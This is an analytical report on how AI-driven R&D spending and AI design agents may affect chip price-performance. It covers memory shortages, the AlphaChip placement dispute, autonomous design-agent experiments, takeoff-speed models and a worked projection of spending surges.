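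Part of that increase is technical progress. Nvidia's B300 processor, used in the GB300, has 288 GB of memory, about twice as much as the H200. The extra memory capacity and speed help with language models but don't raise the chip's peak operations per second. A price-performance measure based on peak operations per second therefore includes the cost of better memory but not the benefit.

Scarcity accounts for the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging limited output in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its capacity. Memory then ran short, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for its EUV machines. Advanced logic was less of a problem, because the four companies used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers and could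 outbid phone makers for more. That will change as Rubin and its rivals move to 3 nm.

Higher component prices account for $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion of capital spending, and Meta raised its plan by $10 billion for the same reason. Microsoft's purchases would have cost $165 billion at the old prices, so each dollar buys about 13% less. The four companies' $32 billion of memory equals about 16% of what buyers paid for AI chips in 2025. By a rough calculation, if memory doubled in price and sellers passed on only the extra cost, AI chips would become about 16% more expensive. The increase would be much larger if sellers kept their percentage margins.

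Nvidia has so far not passed all of this increase on to buyers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the company expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027 because it was honouring old orders at old prices, and it planned new prices for its next financial year. Its commitments to buy components and capacity reached $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier, mostly because of memory contracts lasting several years. Price-performance could therefore stall in 2027 even if Rubin is a large technical improvement. Epoch AI's series would probably miss part of such a change, because it uses one fixed price for most chips. To measure the results of research, forecasters should track performance per dollar of production cost at constant memory prices, alongside what buyers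 pay.

### Most of the new research has not reached buyers

Nvidia spent about $53 billion on R&D between February 2023 and July 2026, about 60% of it in the last 18 months. Even designs on existing nodes have a lead time of about two years, so most of this money has gone into chips that nobody can buy yet. Rubin is the first Nvidia architecture that engineers could have developed largely on boom-era budgets, but the main design work took place when those budgets were less than half their present size. It earned nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. A new node started in 2023 would reach large volumes only between 2028 and 2030.

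The data are also too imprecise to separate plausible values of λ. Suppose, generously, that the research behind the chips sold in 2023–2025 was 1.5 times what it would have been without the boom, and that price-performance would otherwise have improved by 49% a year. It would then have improved by 52% a year with a λ of 0.14 and by 58% with a λ of 0.4, both well within the interval of 36% to 66%. Only a λ close to 1, which gives 74%, would have produced a figure clearly outside the interval, and only if the extra research had time to take effect.

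The best test of whether the extra spending improves price-performance will come from chips that go on sale in 2028 or later. Designers are working on those chips now, with Nvidia's R&D budget at nearly four times its early-2023 level. Engineers are also using AI tools to design them, which will make it harder to tell how much of any improvement came from the spending.

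## Tests of AI tools in chip research and design

Of the three limits on speed, AI tools would ease the shortage of engineers most, because software that does an engineer's work doesn't need years of training or a higher salary. If AI removed the shortage completely and stayed cheap, the exponent on research dollars would rise from the 0.14 in *GATE* towards the 0.4 for research labour. At 0.4, ten times the budget would make progress 2.5 times as fast, instead of 1.4 times. Lead times would shorten only in steps limited by how fast people work, not in those limited by wafers or machines. The effect on duplicated work is disputed.

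Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI design tools or use ones they built themselves. The independent tests cover small tasks and stop before manufacturing.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its baselines

A processor contains large blocks, mostly memory, called macros. Designers decide where each macro goes before software arranges the smaller circuits around them. Google researchers trained a neural network to place macros one at a time on a grid. After the last macro is placed, a program scores the layout on estimated wire length, density and congestion, and the network learns from the score. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared the method with human experts, an academic program called RePlAce, and simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. In 2021 the researchers claimed in *Nature*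 that the method, later named AlphaChip, produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat human ones on power, speed and area.

Google has used AlphaChip in real products. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) counts 10 AlphaChip layouts in one version of the fifth TPU generation, 15 in another and 25 in the sixth. The paper also reports a blind test inside Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, not counting ties. The programs' licences forbid publishing such comparisons, so outsiders can't check them.

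Critics argued that the *Nature* paper had used weak baselines. In a study inside Google, Igor Markov and others claimed that well-tuned simulated annealing did better. Google's reviewers declined to publish it because they thought the experiments did not support its conclusions. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, an academic group, also found simulated annealing stronger in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Goldie and her co-authors replied that this group had skipped training on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many processes to gather training data, stopped training too early and tested designs for old 45 nm and 12 nm nodes. *Nature* investigated and in 2024 published an addendum that upheld the original work. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Goldie and her co-authors invented AlphaChip and Markov works for Synopsys, which sells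 competing software.

Cheng and colleagues revised their study to answer the objections. They started from the trained network that Google released in 2024, doubled the recommended amount of training, used ten times as many data-gathering processes and added 7 nm designs. Across nine combinations of design and process, simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven, while AlphaChip had smaller total timing errors in six. On the two larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases. A commercial program from Cadence had the shortest wires in all but one of the main tests. For one large design, AlphaChip needed the equivalent of about 21,500 hours on one processor, simulated annealing about 900 and Cadence's program under 3.

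These results make it doubtful that AlphaChip beats the best ordinary software in general. They don't show that it fails on Google's own chips, because Google has kept most of the data and some of the code private. Placement researchers were still trying to match experts in 2026. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) attributes AlphaChip's heavy need for training to a lack of intermediate feedback, and favours methods that learn from experts' layouts.

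The dispute matters less for lead time than for chip quality. In Cheng's test, the experts placed the macros of each design in under 12 hours. Designers repeat this step many times as the logic changes, so automating it saves more than one working day, but macro placement is still a small part of a schedule that lasts well over a year.

### Agents that design whole circuits

Since 2025, researchers have built language-model agents that write circuit code, run the design software, read the error reports and try again. *ASIC-Agent* (Allam, Mansour and Shalan, 2025) uses separate agents for logic design, verification and layout, and introduces a benchmark for such systems. *QiMeng* (2025), a project to fully automate processor design, lists four obstacles, including scarce training data and the difficulty of guaranteeing that a design is correct.

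The start-up Verkor has made the best-documented claim that an AI agent designed a processor end to end. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a simple processor. In 12 hours and without human help, it wrote the logic, tested it against a reference simulator, reworked it to run faster and produced a layout file. The processor reached a simulated 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz the engineers had requested, and performed about as well as a cheap laptop chip from 2011.

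Nobody had manufactured the processor when TechSpot reported on it (Kundu, in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*). Its layout uses a university design kit that imitates a 7 nm process but does not match any real factory's process. *En AI har designat en Riscfemma*, in Elektroniktidningen, adds that a production version would need further human work, that the agent sometimes reasoned as if circuits ran line by line like ordinary programs, and that it did not optimise the design unless told to. Without its caches, the processor covers about 0.003 mm², compared with around 800 mm² for a large AI processor, though much of the larger chip is repeated blocks.

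Some engineers suspected that the model had already seen similar open-source processors in its training data. Verkor's next test, described in *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), partly addresses this suspicion. The team asked the agent to design hardware for a memory-compression algorithm that Google had announced in March 2026, and they knew of no existing hardware for it. In about 80 hours the agent produced a design with 5,129 arithmetic units for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The team estimates that the design would cover 5.7 mm² on an older 16 nm process. The agent's tasks have therefore grown very quickly in a few months. But the team had too few servers to simulate more than 64 tokens (short pieces of text). Real use involves thousands, so long inputs could still expose faults.

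Yoshioka's academic test is more informative about reliability. Yoshioka (2026), in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, asked agents to design a converter that turns a continuous signal into numbers, on an open 130 nm process. This is analogue design, one of the hardest skills to hire. Three copies of the same model worked separately:

| What the agent received | Time to a layout that met the specification | Area |
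|---|---|---|
| The specification and a reference design from an older chip | 18.9 hours | 0.036 mm² |
| The specification and a prescribed working method | 26.8 hours, with help from a stronger model | 0.055 mm² |
| The specification only | Did not finish by the deadline, despite human advice and a stronger model | 0.100 mm² |

The agents sometimes reported success when they had failed. The agent with the reference design reported a signal quality of 67 decibels, above the required 60, but a second check gave 57.7. The error came from a quirk in the software that models the wiring. A separate supervising agent helped catch the error by recalculating results from raw data. The design agent then traced the remaining fault to its wiring, rearranged the layout and reached 63.7. All these figures come from simulations that leave out noise and small differences between transistors, and nobody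 made the chip.

Foundries supply their process data under confidentiality agreements, so Yoshioka could not send data on a commercial process to a cloud model. He instead tested two models that ran on university servers, using a commercial 65 nm process. The better one passed five of six tasks, and neither could find the cause of a fault from its symptoms. A chip company can negotiate access that a university can't, but secrecy will still restrict which models can work on the newest nodes and what data they can learn from.

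Human engineers also still choose what to build. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents extended a simple processor and tested it on FPGA boards, while a human set goals, proposed directions and approved the work. The agents assigned to carry out tasks ran 115 simulations and 40 FPGA implementations but only 4 tests on a board. Agents can run many simulations because each takes few resources, but physical tests remain scarce.

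### What companies report about time saved

Several companies report large savings on particular tasks, but no outsider has checked any of the savings in the table. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) collects the claims of Cadence and Synopsys, the two largest American makers of chip design software. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), gives the figure for OpenAI and Broadcom. Bill Dally described Nvidia's result in a 2022 talk.

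| Company | Task | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | One cycle of checking a chip's logic | Under a day instead of five weeks |
| Cadence | Selected design and verification work | Up to 10 times the productivity |
| Synopsys | Producing logic that has passed its checks | Up to 50 times as fast |
| Nvidia | Redrawing thousands of basic circuits for a new node | A few days on a few GPUs for 92% of them, instead of most of a year for about 10 people |
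| OpenAI and Broadcom | Developing the Jalapeño AI chip | Tape-out in about nine months |

Wang warns against multiplying such figures or reading them as cuts in a whole schedule, because the companies chose the tasks and the baselines. Users can also misjudge the time they save. In a 2025 randomised trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are much stronger, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to time engineers instead of asking them how much time they saved.

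Jalapeño is the most relevant case because it concerns an entire AI chip. *Defying Moore* puts 18 months between the start of logic design and the first tests of a finished chip. Subtracting 14 to 20 weeks to make the wafers leaves about 14 months before tape-out, so nine months would be about a third less. The nine-month figure doesn't show how much time AI saved, because the companies may have counted from a different starting point, and Broadcom has years of experience with AI chips and many ready-made circuits.

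Cadence made a stronger claim in June 2026, when it announced an agent that it describes as a fully autonomous design engineer, according to Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026). Architect Labs claimed in August to have made the first chip developed almost entirely by AI. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that claim but concludes that people still define architectures and make the basic design decisions. Chen and colleagues call for open datasets and standard benchmarks, which would let outsiders compare such systems.

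These tools are also very new. Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that Synopsys plans to make its seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026. A chip that engineers start designing with them in early 2027 would reach buyers in late 2028 or 2029.

### Process research

AI has produced much less evidence of faster process research, where the longest lead times are.

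The largest reported speedup is in computing lithography masks. Light blurs as it passes through a mask, so engineers compute distorted patterns that print correctly, which takes a lot of computing. Wang writes that Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys reported doing parts of this work 40 to 60 times as fast. Nvidia said in 2023 that one mask took eight hours instead of two weeks. Most of the gain came from moving the calculation to GPUs, and Nvidia later said that generative AI roughly doubled the speed again. Faster mask calculations don't shorten the time it takes to make wafers, and if a factory can compute all its masks in parallel, they save at most about two weeks per new set.

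In 2023, engineers at the equipment maker Lam Research published a controlled comparison of people and algorithms at recipe tuning. Both searched for machine settings that would etch holes of the right shape into a simulated wafer, with a charge for each recipe tried. The people made faster progress at the start, when experience helped most, and the algorithms were more efficient near the target. When an expert began the search and an algorithm finished it, reaching the target cost half as much as when the expert worked alone. This is the best evidence that AI could reduce the number of test wafers, but the wafers were simulated and the test covered only one of hundreds of steps. Even if AI halved the tests for each step, engineers would still need to run rounds of complete wafers to see how the steps affect one another.

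AI can also propose new materials. Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that its GNoME system had predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Finding candidates may not be the slow part, since the first obstacle to Intel's high-k insulator was depositing the materials.

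Wang cites a 2026 industry analysis that linked AI to 3–5% higher output from factory equipment in selected uses. He also describes a study in which an algorithm proposed dropping 42–74% of the individual tests on some finished chips from the Dutch company NXP. Such tools could lower costs a little if quality does not fall, but neither result measures how quickly a new node's yield improves.

Chipmakers rarely publish how many test wafers a node needs, so outsiders can't tell directly whether AI has reduced the number. Public schedules show no sign that it has. In July 2026, TSMC's chairman still gave five to seven years as the time needed for a new node, although the company had used machine learning in its factories for years.

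### How much a schedule would shrink

If a task takes a share w of a schedule and AI makes it s times as fast, the schedule shortens by w × (1 − 1/s). Suppose a chip takes 30 months, 12 of them design labour. Even if AI does that labour instantly, 18 months remain, so the schedule shortens by 40%. If AI does it four times as fast, the schedule shortens by 30%. Most of the benefit comes from moderate speedups, and going from 10 to 50 times as fast saves only about one more month.

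| Schedule | Total | Work that AI could speed up | Saving if instant | Saving if four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30 months | 12 months | 40% | 30% |
| New design on an existing node, from logic design to sale | 22 months | 14 months | 64% | 48% |
| New process node | 72 months | 12 months (assumed) | 17% | 13% |

The second row is an upper bound because it assumes AI could do everything except two wafer runs. Part of the 14 months is computer time for simulations and layout, which a faster engineer would still have to wait for. The assumption in the last row is a guess, because no public breakdown exists. It could be too high, since wafer processing can take up most of the time in the late stages of developing a node.

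Wang divides the schedule into more stages, also with invented shares. He gives logic design 15%, verification 35%, layout 20%, manufacturing 20% and final qualification 10%. His scenarios apply different speedups to each stage and shorten the whole schedule by 14%, 32% or 50%. A plausible saving for designs on existing nodes is thus about a third, or seven months of a 22-month schedule.

Finding mistakes could save more time than writing circuits faster. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang quotes, 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon, and 75% ran late. Each failure can mean another 14 to 20 weeks for new wafers. If better verification raised first-time success from 14% to 50%, it would save an average of five to seven weeks per project, assuming one extra run per failure. But agents that accept false results, as Yoshioka's did, could add delays instead.

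AI can also relieve the shortage of engineers without shortening any single project. Verkor's founders cite an estimate that verification takes more than half of spending on a leading-edge chip. If agents did half of that work at negligible cost, a company could move about a quarter of its design budget to other chips.

### Would AI researchers duplicate less work?

One argument for a higher λ is that AI systems can share information easily. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has noted that when one copy of a model learns something, every other copy can have that knowledge at once. Within a company, a single program could also assign problems so that no two agents solved the same one by accident. AI that speeds up existing engineers also avoids the coordination costs of a larger team.

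The gain from assigning problems to teams depends on how many good problems there are. In the earlier example, where teams pick at random from 100 problems, going from 50 teams to 100 is equivalent to a λ of 0.68. If a program gave each team its own problem, λ would be 1 up to 100 teams, but any further teams would add nothing. A tenfold surge could use up the good problems quickly.

The opposing argument is that companies would not share their agents' work with rivals. Intel, Samsung and TSMC do not combine their research teams and would not combine their agents either. Verkor dedicates each instance of its agent to one customer and lets no code or memories pass between customers, and chip companies would be unlikely to buy the service otherwise. Rivals would therefore keep repeating each other's work, and faster agents might only help them finish it sooner. Design companies that buy the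 same tools would still share some know-how through the vendor, as chipmakers already do through equipment suppliers.

Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. Wang notes that agents can share training data and mistaken assumptions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent engineers. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In Yoshioka's experiment, the two agents without a reference design worked in isolation, yet both made layouts with the same kind of imbalance at the same component. Two cases are weak evidence, and Yoshioka notes that human designers know this fault well.

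When a company wants the best of many attempts, it gains less from extra attempts if they are similar. Suppose the quality of attempts follows a bell curve and any two attempts have a correlation of 0.5. The best of 100 attempts is then, on average, only about as good as the best of 16 independent ones. Engineers with similar training also make similar attempts, so it matters whether copies of a model are more alike than engineers are. A company can reduce the similarity by using different models or giving the agents different information, but this makes coordination harder.

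No published measurement settles the value of λ for AI researchers in chip development. A useful experiment would give the same design problem to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, increase computing for simulations in proportion, and compare the best results after equal time. Chip design would suit this experiment because software can score many designs cheaply. In process research, the largest group would need 100 times as many test wafers as the smallest, and pilot lines couldn't supply them.

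## Models of a spending surge, with a worked projection

Published models of how AI could speed up its own development include the effect of research spending on computing per dollar, but they use very different values for duplication and delay. With the values in one model, a fourfold rise in chip R&D spending makes price-performance after five years 4.0 times as good as it would otherwise have been, compared with 1.3 times as good with the values in another.

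### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, describes the Full Takeoff Model, which simulates how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. Cheaper computing speeds up that change. In the model, computing per dollar doubles r times each time cumulative spending on chip research doubles.

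This rule is another form of the law of motion, under which H^φ grows each year by an amount proportional to that year's I^λ. H^φ therefore measures all the effective research done so far, and H is that total raised to the power 1/φ. If λ is 1, r equals 1/φ. If λ is lower, data on steady growth can be used to estimate only r × λ, the R&D return.

Davidson estimated the return by dividing the growth of computing per dollar by the growth of cumulative spending, which gave 7.1 for 1970–2008 and 4.3 for 2008–2018. For GPUs between 2006 and 2022, computing per dollar grew 28% a year and cumulative spending 5.4%, which gives the 5.2 that *GATE* later adopted. The spending figures come from the data behind *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, extended to recent years and adjusted for inflation. The returns calculated from transistor counts closely match Davidson's range, but this is weaker confirmation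 than it seems because both calculations rely on the same spending data.

The model includes a moment when investors recognise what AI is worth, after which R&D budgets grow faster. Davidson guesses that they would grow 17% a year after inflation, and would be surprised by growth below 8% or above 35%. He bases this on past expansions. American defence R&D grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space R&D grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, starting from a small base. From 2016 to 2021, ASML's R&D grew 17% a year and Nvidia's 19%, but TSMC's grew only 4–5%. In the boom since 2023, the combined budgets of six large chip companies have grown about 11% a year before inflation, so the industry as a whole has not yet reached his central guess.

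With budgets growing 17% a year and a return of 5.2, computing per dollar grows 88% a year (17% × 5.2), but only in the long run. Growth in the model depends on cumulative research, and a few years of larger budgets add little to a total built up over decades. Davidson estimates the lag at more than ten years, and longer if λ is low. The table shows the growth rate of computing per dollar when annual budgets switch from 4% growth to 17%, with r adjusted to keep the return at 5.2.

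| λ | At the switch | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 37% | 55% | 80% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 32% | 44% | 68% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 27% | 33% | 48% | 88% |

This lag would exist even if every research result reached buyers the same day, so the lead time for chips has to be added to it.

A sudden jump in spending raises growth much faster. With a λ of 0.7, quadrupling the budget at once would raise growth from 21% to 55% a year, more than the gradual rise achieves in ten years. Davidson worries that his model is too conservative because it leaves out such a jump. The worked projection below includes one.

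**Duplication.** The model's "parallelization penalty" (λ) defaults to 0.7. Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* found that the source cited for this value, Tamay Besiroglu's research on machine learning, estimates it at only 0.02 to 0.13. Besiroglu's research mentions the average of 0.2 from Sequeira and Neves's meta-analysis only as a contrast. The default is therefore several times higher than the estimates in the source cited for it.

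When Kannegieter lowered the penalty value from 0.7 to 0.1, the model's most likely date for full automation under its best-guess settings moved from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who tried other settings found a delay of two to three years. These shifts are small because the date depends on much besides chips. The same change has a much larger effect on the speedup from a fourfold rise in chip research, which falls from a factor of 2.6 to 1.15.

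Kannegieter also argues that AI research will be unusually wasteful, because rival companies and countries chase the same results and many investors can't judge the projects they fund. The commenter replied that most research fields have secretive competitors and uninformed investors, so estimates from other fields already include these losses. By the same reasoning, rivalry between TSMC, Samsung and Intel justifies a λ below the average for other industries only if it causes more repetition than rivalry in those industries does.

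In the web version of the model, users can set the number of years between a chip's design and its commercial release. The best guess is 1 year, and the range runs from 0, for new designs that existing production lines can make, to 2.5, for improvements that need a new factory. One year is reasonable for the time from a finished design to its sale, but research spending takes time to produce that design. Past chips suggest about two years from the start of logic design to sales in quantity. The model understates the delay by much more for a new node, because 2.5 years covers building the factory but leaves out most of the research on the process.

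In Davidson's model, AI labour could also take the place of money. Davidson assigns 30% of hardware research to physical equipment and the rest to cognitive work, which AI gradually takes over. In the simplest version, research input is proportional to the amount of AI labour raised to the power 0.7 × f, where f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. If AI does a quarter of the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises research input by 50%. If AI does all of them, it raises research input only fivefold, because the laboratories and pilot lines stay the same. Bottlenecks between tasks, which this version leaves out, would make the gain from partial automation smaller still.

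### GATE's parameters

*GATE* has no research delay, and its λ of 0.14 and φ of 0.077 imply a return on money of only 1.8. It lowers λ to account for scarce engineers but keeps a φ derived from a return of 5.2. That 5.2 was already a return on money, because Davidson measured research in inflation-adjusted dollars. With a λ of 0.14, a φ of 0.027 would have kept the return at 5.2.

The low return greatly affects long-run progress. With a return of 1.8, R&D budgets would have to grow by 15% a year to keep price-performance improving at 27.5% a year. With a return of 5.2, budget growth of 5.3% a year would be enough, which is close to the growth of cumulative spending in Davidson's data. *GATE* therefore implies that progress will slow unless budgets grow much faster than in the past. But φ hardly matters over the first five years of a surge. A fourfold surge with no delay produces a 1.30-fold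 gain in year 5 with a φ of 0.077 and a 1.33-fold gain with a φ of 0.027.

*GATE* notes that money becomes a better measure of research effort as AI replaces engineers. By that reasoning, λ should rise from 0.14 towards 0.4, but the model keeps it constant throughout a simulation.

### A limit on useful parallel work

A constant λ implies, implausibly, that enough spending could make progress arbitrarily fast, however small λ is. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds.

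Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a second quantity, which he calls parallelization technology, to the usual equation. It covers the tools and methods that let people or AI systems divide research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Effective research equals the research effort available or the amount that current tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller. A good simulator raises that limit, since engineers can test many changes at once instead of taking turns on a production line.

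Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint in the past. If he is right, the limit can't be estimated from historical data, because research seldom reached it. A λ estimated from decades of gradual growth would then be reliable for a doubling of effort but could be far too optimistic for a hundredfold rise. Trammell gives no estimate of the limit for any industry, including chips, and proposes measuring it in experiments with increasingly large groups of AI agents. In chip development, the limit is probably much higher for verification than for process research, where it may not be far above today's level of spending.

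In 2025, Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research group Forethought similarly distinguished between AI that improves software, AI that designs better chips and AI that builds more chips. They expected the chip-design loop to run more slowly than the software loop, because factories have to make each new design before anyone can use it.

### The projection

Neither the Full Takeoff Model nor *GATE* was built to isolate the effect of a jump in chip R&D, and Epoch AI warns that *GATE*'s solver can return wrong answers for some parameter values. A calculation with the law of motion alone is easier to check. If annual spending jumps to k times its old level and then stays constant, the law gives

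H(t)/H(0) = (1 + φ × g × k^λ × t)^(1/φ)

where g is the old growth rate, 27.5% a year, and t is the number of years since the jump. Dividing the result by the same expression with k = 1 gives the gain over a world without the surge.

With k = 4, λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.077, k^λ is 1.74, φ × g is 0.0212 and 1/φ is 13. After five years, hardware is 1.184^13 = 9.0 times as good as at the start. Without the surge, it would be 1.106^13 = 3.7 times as good. The surge therefore makes hardware 2.4 times as good as it would otherwise have been.

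With a delay of L years, progress continues at the old pace for L years and at the faster pace after that, so L + k^λ × (t − L) replaces k^λ × t. The table shows the gain from a fourfold surge.

| Parameters | Delay | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.7, φ = 0.135 (Full Takeoff Model's λ and delay, return of 5.2) | 1 year | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 12 |
| λ = 0.4, φ = 0.077 | None | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
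| λ = 0.4, φ = 0.077 | 3 years | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| λ = 0.14, φ = 0.077 (*GATE*'s values) | None | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| λ = 0.14, φ = 0.077 | 3 years | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Over five years, lead time and duplication matter about equally. Starting from a λ of 0.4 with no delay, adding a three-year delay cuts the gain from 2.4 to 1.4, and lowering λ to 0.14 cuts it to 1.3. By year 10 duplication matters more, because the delay lasts a fixed number of years while a low λ slows progress in every year.

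Readers can estimate these results without the formula. When progress runs at 1.74 times the old pace, each year brings about nine months of extra progress. With a three-year delay, a surge has two effective years by year 5, so buyers are about a year and a half ahead of where they would have been. At the old pace, that lead is worth a gain of roughly 1.4 to 1.5.

### Separate delays for design and process

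A new design takes about two years to reach buyers and a new node takes five to seven, so using a single delay for both would hide the difference. Suppose that three quarters of the improvement in price-performance comes from design, memory and packaging, with a lead time of two years, and one quarter comes from new processes, with a lead time of six. This split is a judgement. It gives new processes a larger share than the 13% in Nvidia's own account of its chips, because that figure understates their contribution.

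The rate of progress doesn't change for the first two years. Progress from design speeds up from year 2, and progress from process research speeds up from year 6.

| Rise in spending | λ | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| 2 times | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.65 |
| 4 times | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.40 |
| 4 times | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.50 | 3.09 |
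| 10 times | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.81 |
| 10 times | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 2.27 | 9.06 |

The average lead time in this split is three years, so the year 10 figures match those with a single three-year delay. The figures for earlier years are a little better because some of the spending takes effect sooner. Even so, a tenfold surge improves price-performance by at most about a third within three years.

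All the gain up to year 6 comes from design, memory and packaging. In the case with k = 4 and λ = 0.4, quadrupling only research in those areas gives a gain of 2.6 by year 10, and quadrupling only process research gives 1.2. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of design, because companies spend more than twice as much on it as on process technology and equipment, so quadrupling it costs more. The formula also ignores the limits that old nodes would place on designers if process research did not keep up.

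Davidson's model counts all semiconductor R&D, and he concludes that this may make it too pessimistic about the first years and too optimistic about later ones. He argues that research on chips designed for AI matters most over short periods, because companies can adapt existing nodes to AI programs, while progress over long periods depends on a much wider field that includes materials science.

### How far the other assumptions matter

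To test the other assumptions, each row below changes one of them in the case with a fourfold rise, a λ of 0.4 and the split lead times.

| Change | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| New processes provide half of the progress instead of a quarter | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| The R&D return is 1.7 instead of 5.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Price-performance was already improving by 49% a year | 1.8 | 4.5 |
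| Budgets would have grown by 5.3% a year without the surge | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| The number of engineers rises only gradually | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The return of 1.7 comes from Nvidia's own R&D since 2016, and Epoch AI measured the 49% rate for AI chips. The row on growing budgets is more realistic than the formula, which assumes constant spending. The gain in that row is slightly larger because the surge multiplies a larger budget every year.

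The supply of engineers matters more than any other assumption in the table. The last row applies a λ of 0.4 to the number of people that four times the money could hire. It assumes that the workforce responds to higher pay as strongly as is plausible, so staff numbers are 1.6 times the baseline for the first three years, twice the baseline for the next four and 2.5 times after that. The gain in year 10 falls from 3.1 to 1.6, close to the result with a constant λ of 0.14. If AI systems did the work of the missing engineers at little cost, the gain would move back towards 3.1.

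A limit on parallel work would matter most for the largest surges. Suppose, as an illustration, that current tools and methods can at most double the speed of chip progress, whatever companies spend. With a λ of 0.4, a 5.7-fold rise in spending would reach that limit, and further spending would add nothing. A tenfold surge would then give a gain of 1.7 in year 5 instead of 2.3, and of 4.5 in year 10 instead of 9.1. A fourfold surge would stay below the limit, so its gains would not change.

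The ninefold gain in year 10 is also the least reliable figure for other reasons. By then hardware would be about 110 times as good as at the start, and the formula leaves out physical limits, which would already be slowing progress noticeably. It also assumes that a λ estimated from modest changes in effort holds for a tenfold jump, although the calculation with the best of many attempts suggests that λ falls as the number of attempts grows. The gains in the first five years depend much less on these assumptions.

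The formula also leaves out prices. With a λ of 0.14, a fourfold surge improves price-performance by 13% within five years, and a memory shortage like the one in 2026 could cancel that gain.

### Why installed chips improve later than new ones

All these figures describe newly bought chips, but AI companies' computing power depends on every chip they have in service, and most of those are older.

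In *GATE*, each year's purchases add computing equal to the money spent times H, and the installed stock loses computing at a rate of 30% a year. The 30% comes from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing.

With these values, if new chips improve by 27.5% a year and companies spend the same amount on chips every year, the average unit of installed computing is about 1.7 years old. The installed stock therefore trails new chips by roughly a year and a half. The table shows the result of applying the rule to the fourfold surge, with a λ of 0.4 and the split lead times.

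| Gain over a world without the surge | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | 1.15 | 1.50 | 3.1 |
| All chips in service | 1.04 | 1.25 | 2.4 |

The gap depends on how long chips last and how quickly purchases grow. If chips lost only 15% of their computing power a year, their average age would be about 2.4 years. If spending on chips grew 50% a year, most chips in use would be recent, and the average age would fall to about one year. Better chips therefore spread through data centres faster in a boom.

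But a boom in purchases can also raise the price of chips. *GATE* includes a cost of rapid expansion, because factories, lithography machines and packaging lines take time to build. With the default settings, adding half of the existing stock of computing within a year costs 3.75 times as much as it would without this friction, and doubling the stock costs ten times as much. H leaves out these extra costs. If a boom pushed annual purchases from half of the stock to all of it, computing per dollar would fall by a factor of 2.7, more than cancelling even a 2.4-fold improvement in the chips.

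The modellers chose this steep cost by judgement, because they think chip supply is harder to expand than the supply of ordinary buildings and machines. Purchases of AI chips rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025 while computing per dollar kept improving, so the actual cost of expansion has probably been lower than they assumed. Still, the AI profits that would pay for more chip research would also pay for more chips, and higher demand raises prices long before the research can lower them.
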